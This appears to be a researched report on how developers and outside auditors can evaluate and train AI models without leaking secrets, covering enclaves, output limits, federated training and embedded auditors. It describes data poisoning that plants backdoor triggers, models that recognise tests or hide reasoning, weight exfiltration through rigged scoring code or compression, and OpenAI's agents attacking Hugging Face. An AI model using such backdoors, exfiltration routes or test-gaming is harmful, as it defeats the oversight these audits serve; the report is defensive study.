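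The evidence from finished models is more mixed. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed slightly, though some of that drop may have occurred because the new versions were harder. In another test, an automatic judge found the model stating hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers instead asked the models to list the instructions they had been given, the counts rose to 34 and 6 of 66 tasks. The rules that Kimi K3.1 Pro listed included vocal ranges for a Bach-style harmony, which it could have learned from a textbook. A finding by Schaeffer and Räuker, whose study the paper repeats, is harder to dismiss. Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

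Running secret questions in an enclave prevents that run from leaking them into the training data, but it can't undo an earlier leak or stop a developer from training on similar questions. Auditors can get around earlier leaks by writing new questions. Rewording existing questions can reveal whether a model was tuned to the test, but the auditor has to show that the reworded questions are as hard as the originals, which may require testing both versions on people or models that have seen neither.

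### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer that follows the rules in every run can still mislead people by choosing which run to publish. According to Trask and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that one laboratory had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the best.

Suppose the developer in the running example tests 27 variants, each with a true ability of 60%. Chance moves each score by about 2.2 points. If those errors are independent, the best variant will score about 64.4% on average, although it is no better than the others. The errors of closely related models would be correlated, so the gain would be smaller. In a test for dangerous knowledge, the developer would want a low score and could choose the variant that happened to do worst.

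The enclave could record every run in a public log, so that readers see the chosen variant's score beside the other 26. The log wouldn't include practice runs that the developer did elsewhere on similar questions. The auditor could also retest the chosen variant on fresh questions, which removes the advantage of a lucky first run but uses up another 500 questions.

### Bad questions and hostile code

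The auditor's inputs can be wrong too, by accident or on purpose. If 25 of the 500 reference answers are wrong, a model that knows everything scores 95%. In a test for dangerous knowledge, such errors make a capable model look safer than it is. An auditor could also choose unusually easy or hard questions to get the score it wants. Its published hash shows that it didn't change the questions later, but not that they were suitable in the first place.

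After the run, the developer could inspect 50 questions chosen at random. If 25 of the 500 were faulty, at least one would appear in the sample about 93% of the time. The auditor would have to replace those 50 afterward, and it couldn't show them if they contained dangerous information. A reviewer whom both sides trust could inspect them instead. To prevent biased selection, the two sides could agree on a large pool of questions and let the enclave draw the 500 at random. Godinot and colleagues prefer random sampling partly because a hand-picked set can look as if the auditor chose it to get a particular result. Someone acting for the developer still has to see the pool before agreeing to it.

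The auditor's code is a bigger danger to the developer than its questions. Beers and Toner report that in the 2024 enclave trial, each side could approve or refuse every computation. A careful reviewer would notice a command that sends the weights out, but might miss code that hides them in a legitimate result. A rigged scoring program could ignore the model's answers and use its 500 right-or-wrong marks to encode 62 weights of 8 bits each. The developer can limit how much the program may send out, and can insist on a scoring program short enough to check by hand, although this rules out some complicated tests.

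### Counting the bits that leave

A result that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits of information. There are 501 possible scores on 500 questions, from 0 to 500 correct, so an exact score carries just under 9 bits. Other results can carry much more:

| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| A score rounded to the nearest 5% | 4.4 bits |
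| An exact score on 500 questions | 9 bits |
| A separate mark for each question | 500 bits |
| 500 answers of 200 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens | 1.7 million bits, or 0.2 megabytes |
| All activations for one token, in a model with 80 layers of 8,192 values at 16 bits each | 10.5 million bits, or 1.3 megabytes |
| The weights of a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each | 8 trillion bits, or 1 million megabytes |

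If only one megabyte can leave each day, the weights take a million days, or about 2,700 years, to get out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle behind such egress limits: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method.

Stealing the weights could take far less than 2,700 years. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies thieves who compress the weights before sending them. If a thief accepted a damaged copy with one bit per parameter, the time would fall to about 340 years. If the thief also used a thousand accounts, each with its own daily megabyte, it would fall to 125 days. The limit therefore has to cover everything that leaves the data centre, including logs and error messages. The same paper suggests limiting the connection between the machines that hold the weights and those that assemble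 replies for users.

Text compresses much better than weights do, so a strict limit on output can leave room for ordinary answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes going further with the most capable models. A weaker model would write the full reply and send questions to the stronger one, which could send back only a few bits. This would be awkward for an auditor, who would be testing the pair of models rather than the stronger one alone.

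### What a bit limit doesn't protect

An egress limit protects the weights because they are an enormous file, but many other secrets are small. The number of layers in a model fits in 8 bits, and a page describing a new training method takes up about 3 kilobytes, so one megabyte could hold more than 300 of them. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, developers can regard even the size of the weights file as highly sensitive. To protect facts like these, somebody has to decide what kinds of output may leave as well as how much.

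The limit does little to protect the model's behaviour either, because a rival can train an imitation on the answers without the weights. One megabyte of English a day is roughly 250,000 tokens, or about 90 million a year. That might be plenty for copying a narrow skill, though probably not the whole model. Dangerous answers can also be short. If the model writes working instructions for a weapon, the auditor can take them away in a few kilobytes.

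An output limit sized to protect the weights also does not stop a rigged model from hiding the auditor's questions in its answers, because the 0.2 megabytes in 500 long answers can hold a compressed copy of the questions. In the Gemini pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which prevented this leak.

### The glass-box design

An auditor searching for hidden behaviour needs more than an exact score. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that auditors need access to a model's internals because some models recognise when they are being tested. Their written reasoning may not show this. But the activations for a single token would exceed a limit of one megabyte a day, according to the figures in the table.

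*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes running the analysis where the model is hosted. Protected hardware holds the weights, and the auditor works through an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of tools that return analytical signals without revealing the weights. Everything the auditor takes away passes through a controlled output pipeline, which limits how much of the model the auditor could extract.

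Suppose the auditor has a probe, a small program that reads activations and estimates whether the model represents its input as a test. For 500 questions of 100 tokens each, the raw activations would total about 65 gigabytes. If the probe runs inside the enclave and returns one 16-bit number per question, only one kilobyte leaves the enclave.

The choice of signals matters because some of them expose the weights. In the simple model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient, which measures how y changes with each input, is (w₁, w₂), so an interface that returned it would reveal every weight. Large models are more complicated, but an auditor who could request unlimited gradients would still learn a lot about the weights. The interface would have to return a summary instead, such as which words influenced the answer most.

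The design also gives developers a choice of three deployment topologies, or ways of arranging the system, that distribute trust differently. This choice is intended to get more developers to take part.

Much of this is still a proposal. The paper describes the protected hardware as ready for production, which is fair for ordinary cloud use but optimistic if an attacker can reach the server. It says the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested, and recommends a small pilot facility.

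Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank, has tried part of a similar system. Its design would let auditors record activations, alter them to steer the model, study which parts of the model handle each token, and obtain input gradients. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that in the GLM-5.1 trial, Pour Demain recorded activations inside enclaves and demonstrated its controls on access and outgoing data. The recording tool, described in *vLLM-Lens*, works only with the residual stream, the running values that each layer reads and adds to. Gradients and token routing seem to need other tools.

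GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the trial couldn't test whether the egress rules would stop a skilled auditor from extracting a secret model. A useful next experiment would be to give a hostile team the same interface to a model it hadn't seen and measure how much of that model the team could rebuild.

### Query limits, rounding and noise

Developers and auditors can reduce leaks by allowing fewer queries, rounding results or adding random noise, but each of these makes the audit less informative.

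Query limits protect both sides. Suppose the 500 questions each have four options, and the developer can submit as many models as it likes and see the exact score each time. By systematically changing the models' answers, it could work out the answer key without reading the questions. The key holds 1,000 bits and each score reveals at most 9, so this would take at least 112 runs. A limit of ten runs would keep most of the key secret.

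Limiting the auditor's queries makes it harder to train an imitation of the model, but it also makes the score less certain. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 500 questions and 5 with 100. The auditor also has fewer chances to follow up on a strange answer, which is often how people find unexpected behaviour.

With scores rounded to the nearest 5%, recovering the key takes at least 228 runs instead of 112. But 63% and 67% both round to 65%, so if the developer has agreed to add safeguards above 65%, the rounded score doesn't show whether it has to. Reporting only a pass or fail would show that and reveal less, though nobody would know how close the model came to the threshold.

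Noise can hide how the model did on any one question. A single mark changes the score by 0.2 points. If the enclave adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2 points, changing one mark makes any published score at most about 10.5% more likely. For a model with a true ability of 60%, the noise increases the typical error from 2.2 points to 3.6, as if the auditor had asked only about 190 questions. Someone who can repeat the run 100 times can average the scores and cut the noise to a tenth, so the enclave has to limit the number of runs or return the same noisy score every time.

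These drawbacks are usually minor for a test that produces one score. They are much more serious for an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for and can't specify the right summary in advance. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on access, information and time can make audits less rigorous, and Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not block safety-critical tests. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A developer could therefore set limits that make hidden behaviour almost impossible to find and still claim to have followed the code.

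## Training a model jointly

Training is harder to share than evaluation, partly because the new weights keep traces of whatever went into them. Mistakes also carry forward, since one bad training example changes the weights that every later step starts from.

Training also takes much longer. The 500 answers in the running example took a GPU about eight minutes. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a small language model took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. During that month, a hostile host could attack the machines, or the parties' cooperation could break down.

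"Joint training" can mean three arrangements, and each needs its own threat model:

| Arrangement | What the model's owner or organiser fears | What the contributor fears | What happens to the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor supplies sensitive data for safety training or a classifier | Somebody has poisoned the data | The developer reads the data, or users extract it from the model later | The developer keeps them |
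| An auditor fine-tunes the developer's model to test it | The auditor leaves with the weights, or with a copy that has lost its safeguards | The developer reads the examples, skips some of them or trains a different model | Both sides want them deleted |
| Several parties pool data or computing power | A contributor poisons the model or fakes its share of the work | The organiser or another contributor reconstructs its data | The parties share or publish them |

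In the first case, suppose the auditor has 5,000 documents about dangerous biology, and the developer wants its model to refuse requests for such material. The auditor should treat the developer as at least honest-but-curious about the documents. The developer has to worry about backdoors even if the auditor means well, because a single malicious contractor could slip one into the data. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The nearest precedent is the 2024 enclave trial that Beers and Toner describe, but that trial only evaluated a model, so nobody's data had to end up in the weights.

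The developer can limit the damage by using the documents to train only a classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests. A backdoor could then make the classifier let some dangerous requests through, but it couldn't change the main model. If the classifier returns only "allow" or "block", users would also find it hard to extract the auditor's text from it.

When an auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model as a test, poisoned data hardly matters, because both sides want the copy deleted afterwards. The main risk is to the weights. An enclave suits this case fairly well, since it can train the copy, release a score and shut down.

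If the developer does the training on its own servers instead, the auditor can't easily check how it was done. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a fine-tuning service could skip some of a customer's data or change the settings. A developer with something to hide could do either, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that even training hadn't revealed a dangerous ability. The auditor could add a few harmless invented facts to the training data and ask the tuned copy about them afterwards. Wrong answers would suggest that the developer had skipped some of the data, though right answers wouldn't prove that it had used all of it.

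Pooling is the hardest of the three to describe, because every contributor is also a possible attacker.

### One round of federated training

In federated training, each party keeps its data at home and sends only changes to the model. One round goes like this:

1. A coordinator sends the current weights W to all n parties.
2. Party i trains its copy on its own data for a few steps, which gives new weights Wᵢ.
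3. It sends back the update uᵢ = Wᵢ − W.
4. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the result to the old weights: W_new = W + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n.

The updates can reveal the data. If the model is a simple weighted sum and a party takes one step on one example x, its update is x multiplied by a number, so the coordinator can read off the example up to scale. Larger models and batches make the data harder to recover but don't reliably prevent it.

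Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose parties A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 30 for A and B, 55 for A and C, and 20 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, working modulo 101.

| Party | Update | Masks | What it sends |
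|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 30 + 55 | 89 |
| B | 7 | − 30 + 20 | 98 |
| C | 1 | − 55 − 20 | 27 |

The three messages add up to 214, which is 12 modulo 101. This is the true sum because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

If C's connection fails before it sends anything, the masks it shares with A and B don't cancel. The parties therefore give one another backup shares of their mask secrets beforehand, so that the remaining parties can reconstruct C's masks and remove them. But a dishonest coordinator could receive C's 27, claim that C had dropped out, collect the masks and work out that C's update was 1. To prevent this, each party usually adds a second mask of its own, and the others help remove only one of the two kinds of mask for any given party.

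The sum can also reveal a party's update. If A and B collude, they can subtract their own updates from 12 to get C's. With only two parties, either can work out the other's update alone.

### Hiding updates also hides poison

Now suppose C wants to damage the model and submits an update of 61. Without masks, the coordinator would see 4, 7 and 61 and question C about its update. With masks, it sees 89, 98 and 87. The total of 72 may look odd, but the coordinator can't tell who caused it. Averaging the updates doesn't prevent the attack either, because a party can multiply its update by n to keep its full effect on the model.

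The parties can catch crude attacks like this one without giving up secrecy. Each can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update is below an agreed size, or they can add up the updates inside an enclave running a filter that everyone has read. But a size check won't catch a party that follows the training procedure on poisoned documents, because its update is of ordinary size.

The same conflict arises when the auditor supplies its 5,000 documents directly, because the better the scheme hides them from the developer, the less the developer can check them. How much this matters depends on how many bad documents an attacker needs.

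### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

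The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each setting.

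Poisoning the training data with 100 documents didn't work, but 250 documents worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to poison than the smallest one, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens.

Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The result was the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only by uploading data through the public API.

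These backdoors were simple, and gibberish is a mild harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German. An allowance of 100 documents cannot be assumed safe either, because in earlier work cited by the study, about 100 poisoned examples were enough to corrupt a smaller model during instruction tuning.

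Still, the result undermines a natural rule for accepting data from a party one half trusts, which is to cap its share. A contributor limited to 1% of a large training set could supply the 250 documents thousands of times over. The developer has to inspect the data, and whether it can do so depends on how much there is:

- If 250 of the auditor's 5,000 documents are poisoned, a random sample of 50 will probably include one, as with the faulty test questions earlier. A small team could read all 5,000.
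- If a partner supplies a million documents and 250 are poisoned, the reviewer has to read about 12,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Both estimates assume that the reviewer can recognise poisoned data by reading it, which is easy with random tokens and much harder with a subtly slanted answer. Testing the finished model is a weak substitute for review, because the poisoned models in the study behaved normally when the trigger was absent. A reviewer whom both sides trust seems the best option for small, sensitive datasets. With large datasets, the developer would do better to confine the contribution to a part of the model that it can remove.

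### Pooling data without sharing it

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model with removable parts. They note that federated training has rarely been used for language models because synchronizing the parties adds a lot of overhead and the resulting models perform worse. In their design, each data owner works alone and at its own pace.

Each data owner starts from the same public model of 7 billion parameters, copies some of its layers to make an "expert", and trains only that copy on its private data while the rest of the model stays frozen. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the experts can also work with one another. The owners then hand over their experts, and a router sends each token to the ones that suit it. The largest version combined eight experts into a model with 37 billion parameters. Its average score across 31 tasks was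 about 10% higher than that of the best earlier merging method the team tested at that scale. The experiments used stand-ins for private data, such as news and Reddit posts.

The data stays with its owner, but some of it can be recovered from the expert trained on it. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of each document, and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from the combined model and 1.6% from the mathematics expert alone. The rate was 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data, because some text is easy to guess.

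A rate of 0.7% would mean 35 of the auditor's 5,000 biology documents. That might be acceptable for schoolbooks but not for instructions on making a pathogen. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can influence the weights and adds noise to mask the influence that remains.

FlexOlmo protects each owner's data from the other owners, but it does not by itself stop an owner from submitting a poisoned expert. The damage is reversible, since removing an expert removes everything it learned. The method also depends on a public base model, so an auditor would have to receive a secret model's weights to train an expert for it, unless the training took place inside an enclave.

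### Pooling computing power

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) has nearly the opposite priorities. Strangers helped train its 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful approaches more likely. The strangers' computers generated the attempts at mathematics and programming problems, while only trusted central machines updated the model's weights.

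A volunteer might save money by running a smaller model or by choosing easy problems, so the organisers checked several things:

- Each volunteer's computer sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A trusted validator recomputes the values and compares them, which exposes a substituted or compressed model.
- A formula based on the volunteer's address and the training step determines which problems it gets.
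- An answer must either reach the maximum length or stop at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%, so a volunteer can't cut answers short.
- Rewards must fall within set limits.

Making the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%, and the validator could check an answer up to 100 times faster than a volunteer could generate it. A false reward inside the permitted range would pass the last check. Every volunteer downloads the full weights, so a developer who wants to keep its weights secret couldn't use the scheme as it stands.

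Other projects deal with that problem by splitting the model. *Agora* (2026) reports a public run in which no contributor held the complete weights. The 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. Contributors who together held every part might still try to assemble the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) presents an attempt to prevent the weights from being assembled outside the joint system. It also describes an earlier volunteer project that admitted only approved participants, gave each a full copy of the model and assumed that all their updates were correct.

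The largest of these runs produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. The run shows that untrusted machines can train a fairly large model over ordinary internet connections. Its organisers published the weights, so it provides little evidence about how to protect them.

### Re-running part of a training run

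An auditor might take no part in training and only want evidence about it. A developer might claim, for instance, that it trained the model only on a declared dataset and never on the auditor's questions. The simplest evidence is a record of the training run, parts of which the auditor can repeat. Jia and colleagues introduced this idea as proof-of-learning in 2021. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted it to rules between states, with chips that occasionally save snapshots of the weights for inspectors. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed "proof-of-training-data" the same year. One of their checks relies on a model briefly memorizing the examples it was just trained on, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the data that the record places just before it.

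*SciCheck* (2026) is a recent version of partial re-running. The developer divides the run into segments and, for each one, saves a checkpoint at the start, a list of the data used and the weights at the end. It publishes a commitment to these records. A random draw, based on a number that didn't exist at the time of the commitment, then chooses which segments the verifier will repeat. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test in which a draw picked ten points in the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. Seven passed before the verifier stopped at the eighth, having re-run 34 steps. Although the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, each checkpoint still had to include the optimiser's internal state, the random number generators and the position in the data, because a repeat without them would have diverged from the original run.

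An honest repeat usually goes slightly astray anyway. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. GPUs add numbers in different orders, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance δ and accept a segment if

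‖W_rerun − W_end‖ < δ

A dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the developer wants to invent a history for weights that lie a distance of 100 from the declared starting point. It divides the straight line between the two into 20,000 segments of length 0.005 and declares a learning rate so small that an honest repeat barely moves. Every repeat then ends about 0.005 from the committed weights and passes. SciCheck divides the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, ‖W_end − W_start‖, which here gives about 100%. A poisoned document is harder to catch this way, because its effect on one segment may be smaller than the rounding errors. Donaghy and colleagues criticise both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data on these grounds, citing the 250-document study.

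They responded by removing the tolerance. For OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, they wrote software that produces exactly the same bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. It adds numbers in a fixed order and rounds extremely small numbers to zero on all hardware, because Apple's chips do so. Each random number depends only on a seed and a position, and the order of the data doesn't depend on how many GPUs take part. Anyone can therefore repeat any step on one machine and compare hashes.

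Donaghy and colleagues report a slowdown of about five times relative to optimised software. Their comparison leaves out the hash that the real run computed at every step. With hashing, the six machines processed about 169,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.14 million for the optimised software, so the actual run was closer to seven times slower.

Exact repetition makes spot checks much more useful against hidden data. Judging by its speed and length, the run took roughly 86,000 steps. If a developer had secretly added one poisoned document to each of 250 steps, an auditor who repeated 1,000 random steps would have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one poisoned step. If the developer had put the 250 documents into just five steps, the chance would be about 6%, though Souly and colleagues found that poisoning takes more documents to work when they are densely packed.

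Re-running the training steps has two drawbacks for wary parties. It shows that the developer used the data it declared, but that data may be poisoned. The verifier also needs to see the checkpoints and the data. Gensyn published both, but a developer with secrets would have to let the auditor repeat the steps inside an enclave.

### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that exposure, but proving a training step is even harder than proving an answer, because the proof must also cover the gradients and the update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network.

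LoRA reduces the work of proving a training step because most of the weights don't change. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proofs for LoRA steps on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step used a single training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, which Xia and colleagues estimate is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a modest fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove. With 32 examples per step, it would take about two and a half years if the proving time grew in proportion. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list no model size for it.

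In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to its finished weights, as in the earlier proofs of scores, and proves how well the model predicts text that the auditor chose after the commitment. The proof does not cover the training run, so the work it requires does not depend on how long training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, although the team timed these operations separately rather than as one complete proof. Their threat model allows for a malicious developer and an honest-but-curious auditor.

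The name stands for "proof of training", which overstates what is proved. The method can show that a model is good at something, but not which data made it so. It would suit an auditor who wants to confirm that safety training had its claimed effect and doesn't mind showing the developer the test.

### Training inside enclaves

An enclave can hide the data and the weights during training and sign a statement that links the hashes of the dataset, the code and the finished model. The tools for this are immature. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists one, AICert, but warns that it was still under development in August 2025 and should not be used in production.

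Confidential computing slows training modestly on a single machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed training on eight GPUs. For a model with 41 billion parameters, each step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without it, a 13% increase. The increase was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters. Nearly all of the extra time went on encrypting traffic between the GPUs. With 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown rose to 24%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

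Training across several machines is a bigger problem. Large clusters normally let a GPU send data straight to the network, but Nvidia's protected mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processor over an encrypted link that carries only about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Training a leading model requires thousands of GPUs that exchange data constantly, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how the slower link would affect it.

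| Method | Largest model reported | Cost | What the auditor must see or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate re-running (*ReplayAudit*) | 7 billion parameters, LoRA only | Repeating the chosen steps | The checkpoints and data |
| Exact re-running (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion, full pre-training | Training runs five to seven times slower | The checkpoints and data |
| Proof of each step (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion, LoRA only | About 1,000 times the plain step | The proof software |
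| Proof of the result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens | The proof software; the developer sees the test |
| Enclave (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion, on one machine | 11% to 13% slower, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic | The chip maker and whoever has custody of the machine |

None of this comes close to training a leading model. GLM-5.1, the open model in the enclave trial described earlier, has about 744 billion parameters, over 450 times as many as OPEN-1B. The enclave figures come from timed steps rather than a finished training run. *Covenant-72B* trained a larger model than any in the table, but it addressed untrusted helpers and did not keep anything confidential. There appears to be no published case of a developer and an outside auditor jointly training a leading model while hiding their inputs from each other, or of a developer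 proving how it trained one.

For now, an auditor who wants a leading model to learn from sensitive data has to either trust the developer with that data or use it only to train a small classifier. The classifier could be trained on one protected machine, where the tools already work at a tolerable speed.

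## Auditors who work inside the developer

Enclaves and cryptography let a developer and an auditor work together without seeing each other's secrets. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a less technical approach and began letting auditors' staff work inside their companies. These embedded auditors see many of the developer's secrets. The developer relies on contracts, supervision and limits on what each auditor may open, and beyond these it has to trust the auditors.

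Both companies made ambitious promises in September. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside auditors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". In the agreements that followed, the companies kept these promises for only some auditors.

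### What each side fears

The developer mainly fears that the auditor's staff will carry secrets to a rival, which the staff can do without copying any files. Someone who spends months among a company's researchers will remember which training methods worked, and may later audit a competitor or take a job there.

Suing the auditor afterwards wouldn't repair the damage. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Even that sum would be little compensation for a company that hopes for a trillion-dollar valuation and has lost a decisive secret. METR has a stronger reason to be careful than the threat of a lawsuit, because no developer would let it in again after a leak, but an employee who is about to leave METR may not care about that.

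An honest auditor can also lose secrets to an attacker. METR (2026) reported two near misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. To limit the damage from any one leak, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and withholds the most sensitive information from most of its staff (METR, 2026).

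The auditor has a longer list of fears:

- The developer shows it only selected evidence.
- The developer chooses whom it may interview.
- The developer vetoes or rewrites its findings.
- It comes to depend on the developer's money.

An investigation in summer 2026 showed why the first fear is reasonable. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. Reuters reports that they planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The gaps may have been unintentional, but less attentive investigators would have drawn conclusions from partial records. An auditor should probably treat the developer as covert in supplying records.

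The choice of interviewees can matter just as much. Suppose 200 people worked on a model and ten of them know about a serious problem. An auditor who interviews 20 people at random has about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the ten, but the chance can be zero if the developer picks the 20.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's first choice of embedded auditor was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, which they announced in December 2025 along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will also pay for the audit work directly, and that a group of auditors had argued in an open letter against embedding any firm that does other significant business with the developer.

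Accenture therefore has two reasons to avoid upsetting Anthropic. The companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This does not show that Faculty will soften its findings, but readers of a favourable report would have to wonder whether it had.

The terms for METR look much better. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what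 Anthropic removed.

The ban on architecture protects a valuable secret and usually does little to hinder the auditor. It could matter if a new design let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because the model would then be harder to monitor.

METR is so far alone in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Auditor named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
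| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the auditor can publicly challenge redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more afterwards.

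UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank can't remove, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

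### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four auditors, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe what each auditor will do.

| Auditor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people, four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Mostly pre-approved interviewees; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
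| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce: six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Pre-approved interviewees; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
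| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a second assessment, with broader access, for about eight weeks in early 2027. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

Apollo's interview rules are unusually detailed. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

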